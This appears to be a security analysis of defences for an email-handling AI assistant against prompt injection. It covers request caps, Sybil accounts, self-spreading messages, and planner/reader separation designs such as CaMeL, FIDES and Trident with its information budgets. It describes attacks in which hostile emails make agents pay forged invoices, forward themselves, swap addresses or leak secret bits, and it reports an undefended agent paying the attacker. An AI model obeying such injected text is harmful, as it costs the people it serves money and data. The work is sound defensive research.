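When untrusted text enters a model's context, MITRE ATLAS advises restricting the model's tools according to the possible consequences. Its advice on request limits does not tie those limits to consequences.

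### Attackers who need one try, or feedback

OWASP and MITRE ATLAS both warn that request limits do little against an attack that needs only one or a few tries. Any cap above zero lets in the first copy of a rehearsed email, so the firm has to reduce *D* to limit that loss.

Caps are more useful when an attacker can learn only from the target. In a case recorded by MITRE ATLAS, researchers found that Proofpoint, an email security product, left its model's scores in email headers, and they sent many emails through the system to collect the scores. A limit on messages would have slowed the collection, and removing the scores would have cut off that source of feedback.

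The firm's assistant gives the sender feedback whenever it replies. If the firm allows five emails a day from each sender, one address would need 160 days to make 800 tries. An attacker with 32 addresses could make the same number in five days.

Delaying replies slows attackers even if they use extra addresses, because each rewrite depends on the result of an earlier try. If replies to strangers are delayed by a day, an attacker who needs 20 rounds of feedback has to wait about 20 days. But in the AI4I experiments, successful jailbreaks usually took only one or two rewrites. A one-day delay would hold up such an attacker for only a few days, and it wouldn't slow someone testing on a private copy at all.

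### An attacker with many accounts

Attackers can spread their requests across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using its answers to train their own models.

That averages about 670 exchanges per account, although the split was probably uneven. A per-account limit would have needed to be below that average to reduce the total much, and the developers could have responded by opening more accounts. They used companies that resell access to AI models, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

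Anthropic looked for signs of coordination between accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and very similar prompts, and detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. Looking for coordination works best when an attacker needs many similar requests. An attacker who needs to send the firm 200 varied emails leaves much less evidence.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists Sybil queries, which are requests spread over many false identities, among the threats from users of AI services. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) includes an attacker's ability to evade limits in its definition of a query budget, along with the attacker's money and the restrictions the provider enforces.

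Even if attackers couldn't get around a cap, it wouldn't limit how much they learn from each answer. Libon and colleagues tested a defence that alters a model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. They made the copy significantly more accurate, without sending another request, by deleting repetitive passages from the answers they had collected.

Operators can make extra accounts more expensive for attackers. OWASP suggests identity checks, multifactor authentication and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups. Suppose an attacker can make *k* tries with each account, each try succeeds with probability *p*, and each success gains the attacker *G*. The expected gain per account is *k* × *p* × *G*, so the attack loses money on average if an account costs more than that.

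With five tries per account, *p* = 0.5% and a gain of $2,000, an account would have to cost at least $50. If a rehearsed text works half the time, an account would have to cost $1,000 even with a limit of one try. Checking customers' identities might raise the cost of an account to $50, but a new email address costs almost nothing. The calculation also assumes that the attacker wants a profit, which a spy or a vandal may not.

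### An attacker who fills the quota

A whole-system cap limits the total number of tries, but it also lets an attacker shut out real users. MITRE D3FEND's *Excessive Queries* describes attackers who overwhelm an AI system with large numbers of ordinary requests, causing queues and sometimes making the service unavailable. With the firm's cap of 50, an attacker could send 50 harmless emails every night and stop the assistant from reading any customer's email during the day.

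Separate user limits don't necessarily solve this. In each Secureworks allowance above, the organisation's limit is five times the user's, so five people who used up their own allowances could exhaust the organisation's. MITRE ATLAS describes someone who obtained the API key of MathGPT, a maths tool built on GPT-3, and could have used it to exhaust the tool's query budget. An attacker doesn't always need many requests, though. The same person made MathGPT hang with one prompt telling it to compute forever.

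Setting caps by sender can restore much of the lost service. Suppose 80 of the firm's 100 daily emails come from known correspondents and 20 from strangers. The firm could reserve a daily allowance for each group and accept at most five emails from any known sender. A flood from new addresses would then use up only the strangers' allowance.

At *p* = 0.5%, the 20 emails from strangers would cost the firm $200 on average if all of them were hostile. An attacker who controlled one known correspondent's mailbox could send five more, adding $50. The firm could therefore process all 100 emails on an ordinary day, whereas a flat cap of 50 would delay half of them. It would stay within its $500 limit unless attackers controlled more than six known mailboxes.

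This arrangement assumes that most known correspondents are honest. The firm also has to verify that an email from a familiar address is genuine, because an attacker can forge the sender's name. Against a rehearsed attack, the 20 emails from strangers could still cost $20,000. The firm could avoid this loss by letting the assistant answer strangers but not pay their invoices.

Delaying messages from unknown senders helps against a sudden flood. If the assistant waits an hour before reading email from strangers, someone may notice that 10,000 messages have arrived and delete them before it reads any. The delay doesn't stop a single convincing email.

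Genuine new customers are still the hardest to protect. If the strangers' queue contains 10,000 hostile emails and 20 real ones, choosing 20 at random gives each real email a 0.2% chance of being read. Taking one email from each sender in turn works better if the attacker has only a few addresses, but not if every hostile email comes from a different one. The firm may need to give new customers another way to reach it, such as a telephone number or a web form that is harder to flood.

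OWASP allows exceptions to these limits for emergency dispatch, medical triage and other urgent work, where delaying or blocking a real request could do serious harm. Attackers could also trigger an automatic shut-off, so the operator needs people who can take over when the assistant stops.

### Messages that spread themselves

A hostile email could include an instruction to forward it to everyone in the assistant's address book. If the recipients use similar assistants, each forwarded copy is another try at the attack. A limit on new recipients would slow the spread, though it restricts outgoing messages rather than incoming ones.

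Suppose each affected assistant sends the text to *k* new assistants an hour, and each copy succeeds with probability *p*. The number affected then multiplies by about 1 + *k* × *p* every hour. If cleaning an assistant takes *T* hours, each one affects about *k* × *p* × *T* others before it is cleaned. The outbreak shrinks if that number is below 1.

| New recipients per affected assistant | Time for one affected assistant to become 10,000, at *p* = 50% | Cleaning time needed for the outbreak to shrink |
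| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 an hour | about 4 hours | under 6 minutes |
| 1 an hour | about 23 hours | under 2 hours |
| 1 a day | about 23 days | under 2 days |

These figures assume that the text always reaches new, equally vulnerable assistants, so a real outbreak would slow down as it ran out of targets. A rate limit can be valuable even if it never blocks the attack completely, because two days might be enough time to clean thousands of assistants, while nobody could do it within six minutes of infection.

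Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, posed the same problem. In January 2003, one worm infected an estimated 75,000 machines in 30 minutes. Williamson had already argued in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that worms spread far faster than people could respond, and proposed an automatic limit on connections to new machines.

An infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections and often returns to machines it has contacted recently. A throttle can therefore allow connections to recent contacts immediately and release the others from a queue at a slow, fixed rate. A worm quickly fills the queue, which alerts the operator.

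The throttle that Twycross and Williamson describe in *Implementing and Testing a Virus Throttle* took less than a second to stop a real worm, Nimda-D, from spreading. In *Design, Implementation and Test of an Email Virus Throttle*, Williamson applied the same idea to email viruses, which send messages to many different addresses much faster than people do, and designed the limit to leave normal traffic alone.

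The firm could similarly limit its assistant to one unprompted email a day to a new address. This would hardly affect the assistant's work, which is mostly answering people who wrote first. Hostile text could still spread through replies, but only to people who wrote to the firm. The method would suit a marketing or research agent less well, because its normal job may be to contact many new people or sites.

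The worm tests don't provide a success rate for text that spreads through language models. Firms may also have different incentives for throttling outgoing messages than for capping input. Throttling mainly protects other people's systems, so a firm that considers only its own losses may see little reason to pay for it.

### No tested cap based on damage

There appears to be no published example of an input cap that an operator calculated from potential damage and then deployed or tested. Some companies may use one privately, and security engineers may already use their judgement to set lower limits for more dangerous agents. Neither practice would show whether the firm's cap of 50 emails works better than a limit based on its usual volume of mail.

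A useful test of these caps would run an assistant on a simulated mailbox for several weeks, with a realistic mix of ordinary and hostile emails. AgentDojo and similar benchmarks score each task separately, so they can't measure the effect of a daily cap. The test would need to measure how much money is lost and how long genuine customers are delayed under each cap. Its attackers should be able to rehearse privately, use many addresses and fill the quota on purpose.

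The test should also include an assistant with no input cap and a lower payment limit. If that assistant loses no more money than the capped one and delays fewer customers, the firm has little reason to cap its incoming mail.

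## Capping how much information untrusted text can pass to the planner

An input cap limits the number of emails, but one email can hold a complete set of instructions. An influence budget limits how many bits of information can pass from the email to the model that plans the assistant's actions. A budget of *b* bits can distinguish at most 2^*b* possibilities.

### One model plans and another reads

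Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, sits between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are as follows:

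1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller passes the text of the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the controller shows the user the summary.

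Hostile text in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't trigger a tool call, because the only model that reads it has no tools. Willison made one exception to the separation between the two models. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, software can check that the answer is one of them and then safely pass it to the privileged model. Influence budgets build on this exception.

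Willison also called the design "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker might also persuade users to paste hostile text into their own requests.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, apply the exception to an agent that finds this month's invoices among many files and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and reports only whether it contains an invoice. An attacker can write a file that the model wrongly counts as an invoice, but could have achieved the same result by sending an actual invoice.

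### Tracking where each value came from

Separating the models doesn't stop an attacker from changing the details that the quarantined model extracts. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example from Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document at the address given in the meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document there without seeing the address.

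Google DeepMind's CaMeL system addresses this by tracking data. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program before the system reads anything from outside. An interpreter then runs the program and tags each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where each value came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks the tags against a set of rules before every tool call. An address taken from the meeting notes is untrusted, so the interpreter can block the email or ask the user about it.

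*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure on the AgentDojo benchmark than filtering tools or marking outside text, and completes only modestly fewer tasks. However, somebody has to write and update its rules.

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks data, but its planner chooses one action at a time. FIDES hides untrusted values in variables (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). If the planner opens a variable containing untrusted text, FIDES refuses any consequential tool call the planner makes afterwards.

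Costa and colleagues also rank answers by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no answer, to a choice from a longer list, to free text. An operator could therefore let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer about a stranger's email, because the email could pass only one bit to the planner.

With GPT-4o, FIDES stopped every real attack in AgentDojo but completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an ordinary agent with no rules. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of this test because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them, so the result doesn't show how many more tasks FIDES would complete with them.

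### When the email has to decide the plan

A plan fixed in advance, like an *APEX* contract, can't cover a request to do whatever an email asks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that CaMeL and FIDES both struggle when untrusted data specifies the actions the task needs.

Fixed plans can also fail without an attack. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a missing software component, which can stop an otherwise correct plan. They argue that agents need to revise their plans as they work, even though this lets untrusted data influence the plans. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or permissions, so a system that never changes its plan can still score well. Costa and colleagues count 20 tasks in which the right actions or final answer depend on what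 the agent reads. Seven of those are among the 16 banking tasks, which most resemble the firm's work.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that can keep adapting but cannot see the parts of a web page that strangers may have written. The planner can ask a second model about the hidden parts, and the answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. On ten test websites, agents with this protection completed about as many tasks as agents without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

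Restricting the type of answer doesn't by itself impose a tight limit, because an ordinary whole number can hold an eight-digit account number. Nikolić and colleagues also set no limit on the total information in a series of answers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a successor to the FIDES work, instead lets the planner take the rules into account and ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data.

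### How Trident charges for an answer

*Trident* (November 2026) adds a budget for how much information untrusted text can pass to the planner over the whole task. None of the ten earlier systems it compares itself with had such a budget. Trident uses three models. The planner proposes actions and never reads untrusted text. The data model reads that text but has no tools. The policy model writes permission rules from the user's request and an administrator's standing rules, and has no access to the contents of the outside text. A reference monitor checks everything the three models produce.

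The planner can see an answer only if the monitor has a finite list of the possible values in advance. The monitor then counts log₂ of the number of possible values against the influence budget, *β*. For any other answer, the planner gets only a label, which it can pass to a tool but can't use to read the answer.

| Question | What the planner receives | Charge to *β*, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
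| Is something true? | yes or no | 1 |
| Which of *k* categories fits? | a category | log₂ *k* |
| Which of *n* candidates matches? | a candidate, or "none" | log₂(*n* + 1) |
| How many are there, up to *N*? | a number from 0 to *N* | log₂(*N* + 1) |
| What are the details? | a label for sealed text | 0 |
| Can you draft a reply? | a label for sealed text | 0 |

The monitor counts the same amount of information toward the limit whether the answer is "yes" or "no", because either answer reveals which of the two possibilities holds. It also counts less obvious signals, such as the length of a list.

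In the paper's main example, a manager has forwarded an email from a caterer, and the company has three vendors on file. The planner sends the data model a form with four questions:

- Does the email contain an invoice? This costs 1 bit.
- Which of the three vendors sent it? This costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.
- What is the amount? The answer stays sealed.
- What would be a suitable reply? The draft stays sealed.

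The form has 2 × 3 = 6 possible combinations of visible answers, so it can pass about 2.58 bits to the planner. An attacker can write an email of any length, with any instructions, but can only choose which of the six combinations the planner sees.

If the planner proposes a payment, the monitor takes the account number from the vendor's record and limits the payment to $5,000. An injected line with new bank details fails because those details didn't come from a trusted record. But the amount comes from the email, so an attacker can still inflate it up to the limit.

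A failed action also gives the planner information. Hostile text might make the data model return an invalid answer, for example, or name an amount above the limit. Whenever hidden data could affect whether an action succeeds, the monitor deducts one bit from a second budget, the feedback budget *σ*. It reserves this bit before trying the action and skips the action if too little of the budget remains.

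With feedback included, the invoice form followed by an attempted payment can end in ten ways. The form can fail, which is one. If it succeeds but finds no invoice, there are three endings, one for each possible vendor. If it finds an invoice, the payment can succeed or fail for each vendor, which gives the other six.

In one recorded run, the user asked an agent to compare two suppliers' offers, choose the cheapest that could arrive on time, and pay the supplier's usual account. A note in one offer gave the attacker's account as the new payment account. The planner's query about whether each offer could meet the deadline counted as 1 bit per offer, and its query about which of six past transactions was with the chosen supplier counted as 2.8 bits. The number of records returned after the payment added 6 bits and feedback added 4, for a total of 14.8 bits. Trident paid the right account in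 all three runs of this task, while an undefended agent paid the attacker every time.

### The limit on what an attacker can choose

The theorem concerns the "observable trace" of a run, which is the sequence of the planner's proposals, the monitor's replies and the tool calls that go ahead. It includes the names of the tools and any arguments the planner wrote itself, but not the contents of sealed text. Hold fixed the user's request and other trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's decisions. Then all the texts an attacker could write lead to at most

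2^(*β* + *σ*)

different traces, rounded down to a whole number. The proof has two steps.

First, suppose two emails lead to the same sequence of charged replies. The planner then receives the same information in both runs, because every other reply it receives depends only on things the attacker can't change. With the random choices fixed, it makes the same proposals in both runs, so the charged replies determine the trace.

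The second step counts the possible sequences of replies by drawing them as a tree, which branches wherever the monitor gives a charged reply. If a reply has *d* possible values, its charge *c* is at least log₂ *d*, so *d* is at most 2^*c*. Suppose *r* bits remain before this reply and *r* − *c* after it. If each branch leads to at most 2^(*r* − *c*) endings, the total is at most

*d* × 2^(*r* − *c*) ≤ 2^*c* × 2^(*r* − *c*) = 2^*r*.

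Each ending counts as one trace, so the inequality holds there. Working backwards extends it to the start, where *r* = *β* + *σ*. The argument still works when the planner chooses each question after seeing earlier answers. For the invoice example with *β* = 3 and *σ* = 2, the theorem's upper bound is 32 traces, and the actual number is ten.

If both budgets are zero, there is only one possible trace, and nothing in the email can change what the agent visibly does. The agent could still forward the email or put a sealed summary into a message, but it couldn't use the email's contents to decide whether to pay the caterer.

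The bound doesn't depend on the models behaving well, so it holds even if the data model obeys every hostile instruction it reads. However, every tool call must pass through the monitor, and each tool must correctly declare what data it reads and changes. Timing and the length of sealed text must also reveal nothing to the planner. Trident's developers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and verified selected parts of the monitor's code, but they haven't verified the whole implementation.

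### Tests on tasks that depend on untrusted text

Trident's developers built a benchmark called ReplanInject, with 45 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. In 43 of them, the content that carries the attack also decides part of the plan. Each task has two attacker goals and four styles of hostile text, which makes 360 attacked runs. They ran the set three times for each model.

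The table shows results for GPT-4.1. Progent is the permission system described earlier, in which a language model updates the rules as the agent works. The attack rates apply if the user approves every request, and the costs are averages per run.

| System | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | $0.01 |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0% | $0.06 |
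| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | $0.03 |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | $0.04 |
| Progent | 35.4% | 33.1% | $0.03 |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | $0.10 |

Counting runs with and without attacks, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215. In 574 runs, its rules blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker but depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. CaMeL let no attacks through, but it failed in about nine in ten runs, which is too often for a firm to use it.

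Across the four models tested, Trident completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack. When the user approved every request, at most 4.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12.9% to 68.1% against undefended agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Trident completed fewer tasks than FIDES with approvals (64.4% compared with 75.2%), but more attacks succeeded against FIDES when the user approved every request.

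No attack on ReplanInject succeeded against Trident when its developers assumed a careful reviewer instead of testing with real people. They counted an attack as stopped if an approval request had shown the attacker's call, for example by naming the attacker's account. Trident made about one request per run, and between 5.7% and 8.8% of these requests showed an attacker's call. If a user wrongly approved one in ten of those, at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed. But paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and at that rate the share of successful attacks would be close to the figure for approving everything.

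The developers also tried attacks tailored to Trident, using GPT-4.1. An automated search that rewrote hostile texts over ten rounds succeeded 6.3% of the time when the user approved every request. The most effective attack presented the attacker's details as a correction to something the user had asked for, and succeeded 10.0% of the time. Each successful attack still needed an approval request that showed the attacker's call. An attempt to overwhelm the user with approval requests hardly changed the number of requests.

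These results have some weaknesses as evidence about the firm's assistant. The same people designed the system and the benchmark, and they wrote the administrator's rules by hand. With generic rules, Trident still completed 52.5% of attacked runs with GPT-4.1, and attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time, so the handwritten rules seem to matter less than one might fear. The developers also deliberately avoided the newest models, because they resist the attacks used in such benchmarks and would make it hard to measure what a defence adds.

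Trident did worst when the plan depended most on the email. In 18 tasks, the actions and their number depended on the content, and Trident completed only 22% to 41% of these tasks under attack. In three others, the user's only instruction was to do what a message asked. If the user approved everything, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks on these three tasks succeeded, because the attacker's instruction looked just like the ones the user wanted the agent to follow.

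The developers read the records of 48 failed runs with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that only one failed because the planner needed text it wasn't allowed to see. In 27 runs the planner picked the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18 the data model answered incorrectly or the planner stopped early. Better models might therefore complete more of these tasks without loosening the limits.

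Trident cost between $0.10 and $0.24 per run, depending on the model, so processing the firm's 100 daily emails would cost $10 to $24. That is small compared with the $500 a day the firm is willing to lose, though with GPT-4.1 Trident cost about eight times as much as an undefended agent. A run took 34 seconds on average with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would hardly matter for answering email.

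### The budgets did not stop any of these attacks

The developers set both influence budgets too high for any run to reach, so the test results don't show that the budgets work. The low attack rates came from sealing untrusted text, checking permissions and asking the user. No piece of the hostile text longer than 46 characters reached the planner, while undefended agents typically received nearly all 428 characters.

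A typical run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback. To estimate the effect of tighter budgets, the developers went back through the recorded runs and marked any that exceeded a chosen cap as failed. They counted an attack as stopped only if the run had exceeded the cap before making the attacker's call.

| GPT-4.1 on ReplanInject | No effective cap | 32 bits for each budget |
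| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed under attack | 54.2% | 49.0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, every request approved | 4.1% | 3.1% |

The cap removed about a quarter of the successful attacks and a tenth of the completed tasks. For the other three models, it lowered attack success to between 0.5% and 1.8%, but also lowered the share of completed tasks by 8 to 15 percentage points. A real planner might do better than in this replay, because it can see how much of its budget is left and could ask fewer questions. The replay also doesn't account for attackers who know the cap and could adapt to it.

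The developers suggest setting the budgets from runs without attacks. The 95th percentile of successful runs ranged across models from 39 to 88 bits for influence and from 10 to 23 bits for feedback. In replays of the runs, caps at these levels reduced completed tasks by 1 to 5 points and successful attacks by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Like the thresholds in RATION, budgets set this way are based on normal use rather than the damage an attack could do.

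### How much harm a few bits can do

A 32-bit budget allows about 4.3 billion traces. In the replay, each of the two budgets had 32 bits, so the theorem's limit was 2^64, or about 18 quintillion traces. An eight-digit account number takes only 27 bits to specify, so an attacker could in principle pass one to the planner through 27 yes-or-no answers. The budget alone wouldn't prevent this, but Trident's monitor also rejects questions that request verbatim text, and payment accounts must come from trusted records.

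Even one bit can decide whether the firm pays a forged invoice, so the number of traces available to an attacker is a poor measure of the damage. If the invoice form listed 100 suppliers instead of three, it would pass 7.6 bits and allow 200 combinations, but if payments could go only to accounts on file, the worst result would still be one undeserved payment to a real supplier. If the planner instead received a yes-or-no answer about whether a supplier had changed its bank details, and updated the account after a yes, that single bit could send $2,000 to a thief.

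Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering. The attacker gives the agent false information that leads it down a harmful branch the plan already contains. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87.8% of 74 such attacks succeeded against a version of CaMeL that operates a computer.

They then restricted what each branch could do, such as which sites it could contact and what values it could send. No attack in their benchmark succeeded against the restricted agent, which kept 97% of its performance on ordinary tasks. These restrictions reduce *D* without limiting the number of bits. They don't check whether the information that selects a branch is true, so a branch for paying invoices would still pay a forged one if the recipient and amount were within its limits.

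No existing design prevents untrusted text from distorting a model's judgement. Qu and colleagues say CaMeL fully protects the choice of tool calls and the flow of data into them, but not the model's judgement of what it reads. A budget limits how many different judgements can reach the planner, but it can't make the data model's answer correct, because a false "yes" uses the same one bit as a true "yes".

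### What the budgets leave out

Sealed text can carry any amount of information into a tool without using the budget. If the firm's assistant can pay any amount up to $2,000, a forged invoice can specify one of about 200,000 amounts in whole cents, which is nearly 18 bits of information. Because the amount stays sealed, the monitor doesn't count those bits, and payments of $20 and $1,900 can have the same observable trace. Only the payment limit caps this loss. An attacker can also distort a sealed reply or summary, and a distorted summary can mislead the user without any further tool call.

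The budgets also don't limit what the agent reveals to others. *Trident* gives the example of an agent that reveals the user is free at a certain time by accepting a meeting invitation. The developers suggest a separate budget for what each recipient can learn, but they haven't built one.

An agent can leak a secret without sending a message that contains it. Dongol describes an injection that makes an agent fetch a newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and the attacker's web page if it is 1. An allowlist permits the first request and blocks the second, so an attacker who can see whether the request went through learns the bit. Dongol's attacker can observe more than an outsider usually could, but the example shows why a cap on how much untrusted text can influence the agent can't also serve as a cap on how much secret information leaks out.

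Each task also starts with a new budget. If the firm's assistant handled 50 emails a day as separate tasks and sent the planner one invoice form for each, the forms would pass it about 129 bits a day. That total would matter less to the firm than the 50 chances to trigger a payment. At $2,000 per email, the emails could cost the firm the whole $100,000, even if each influenced the planner by only one bit. The firm would still have to count messages or limit its daily payouts.

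Trident limits what an attacker can carry over from one task to the next. It treats anything that earlier agent tasks wrote as untrusted, so a note planted in a file can't later reach the planner without counting against the budget. When several agents work on the same task, they can share one pair of budgets, and the theorem then covers all their planners together. In a small test of this arrangement with GPT-4.1, 1.1% of attacks succeeded when the user approved everything.

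The firm could also share one budget across a day's mail, though nobody appears to have tested this. Not counting feedback charges, a budget of 129 bits a day would let the assistant send about 50 invoice forms. As with a cap on emails, an attacker could use up the day's allowance with worthless messages.
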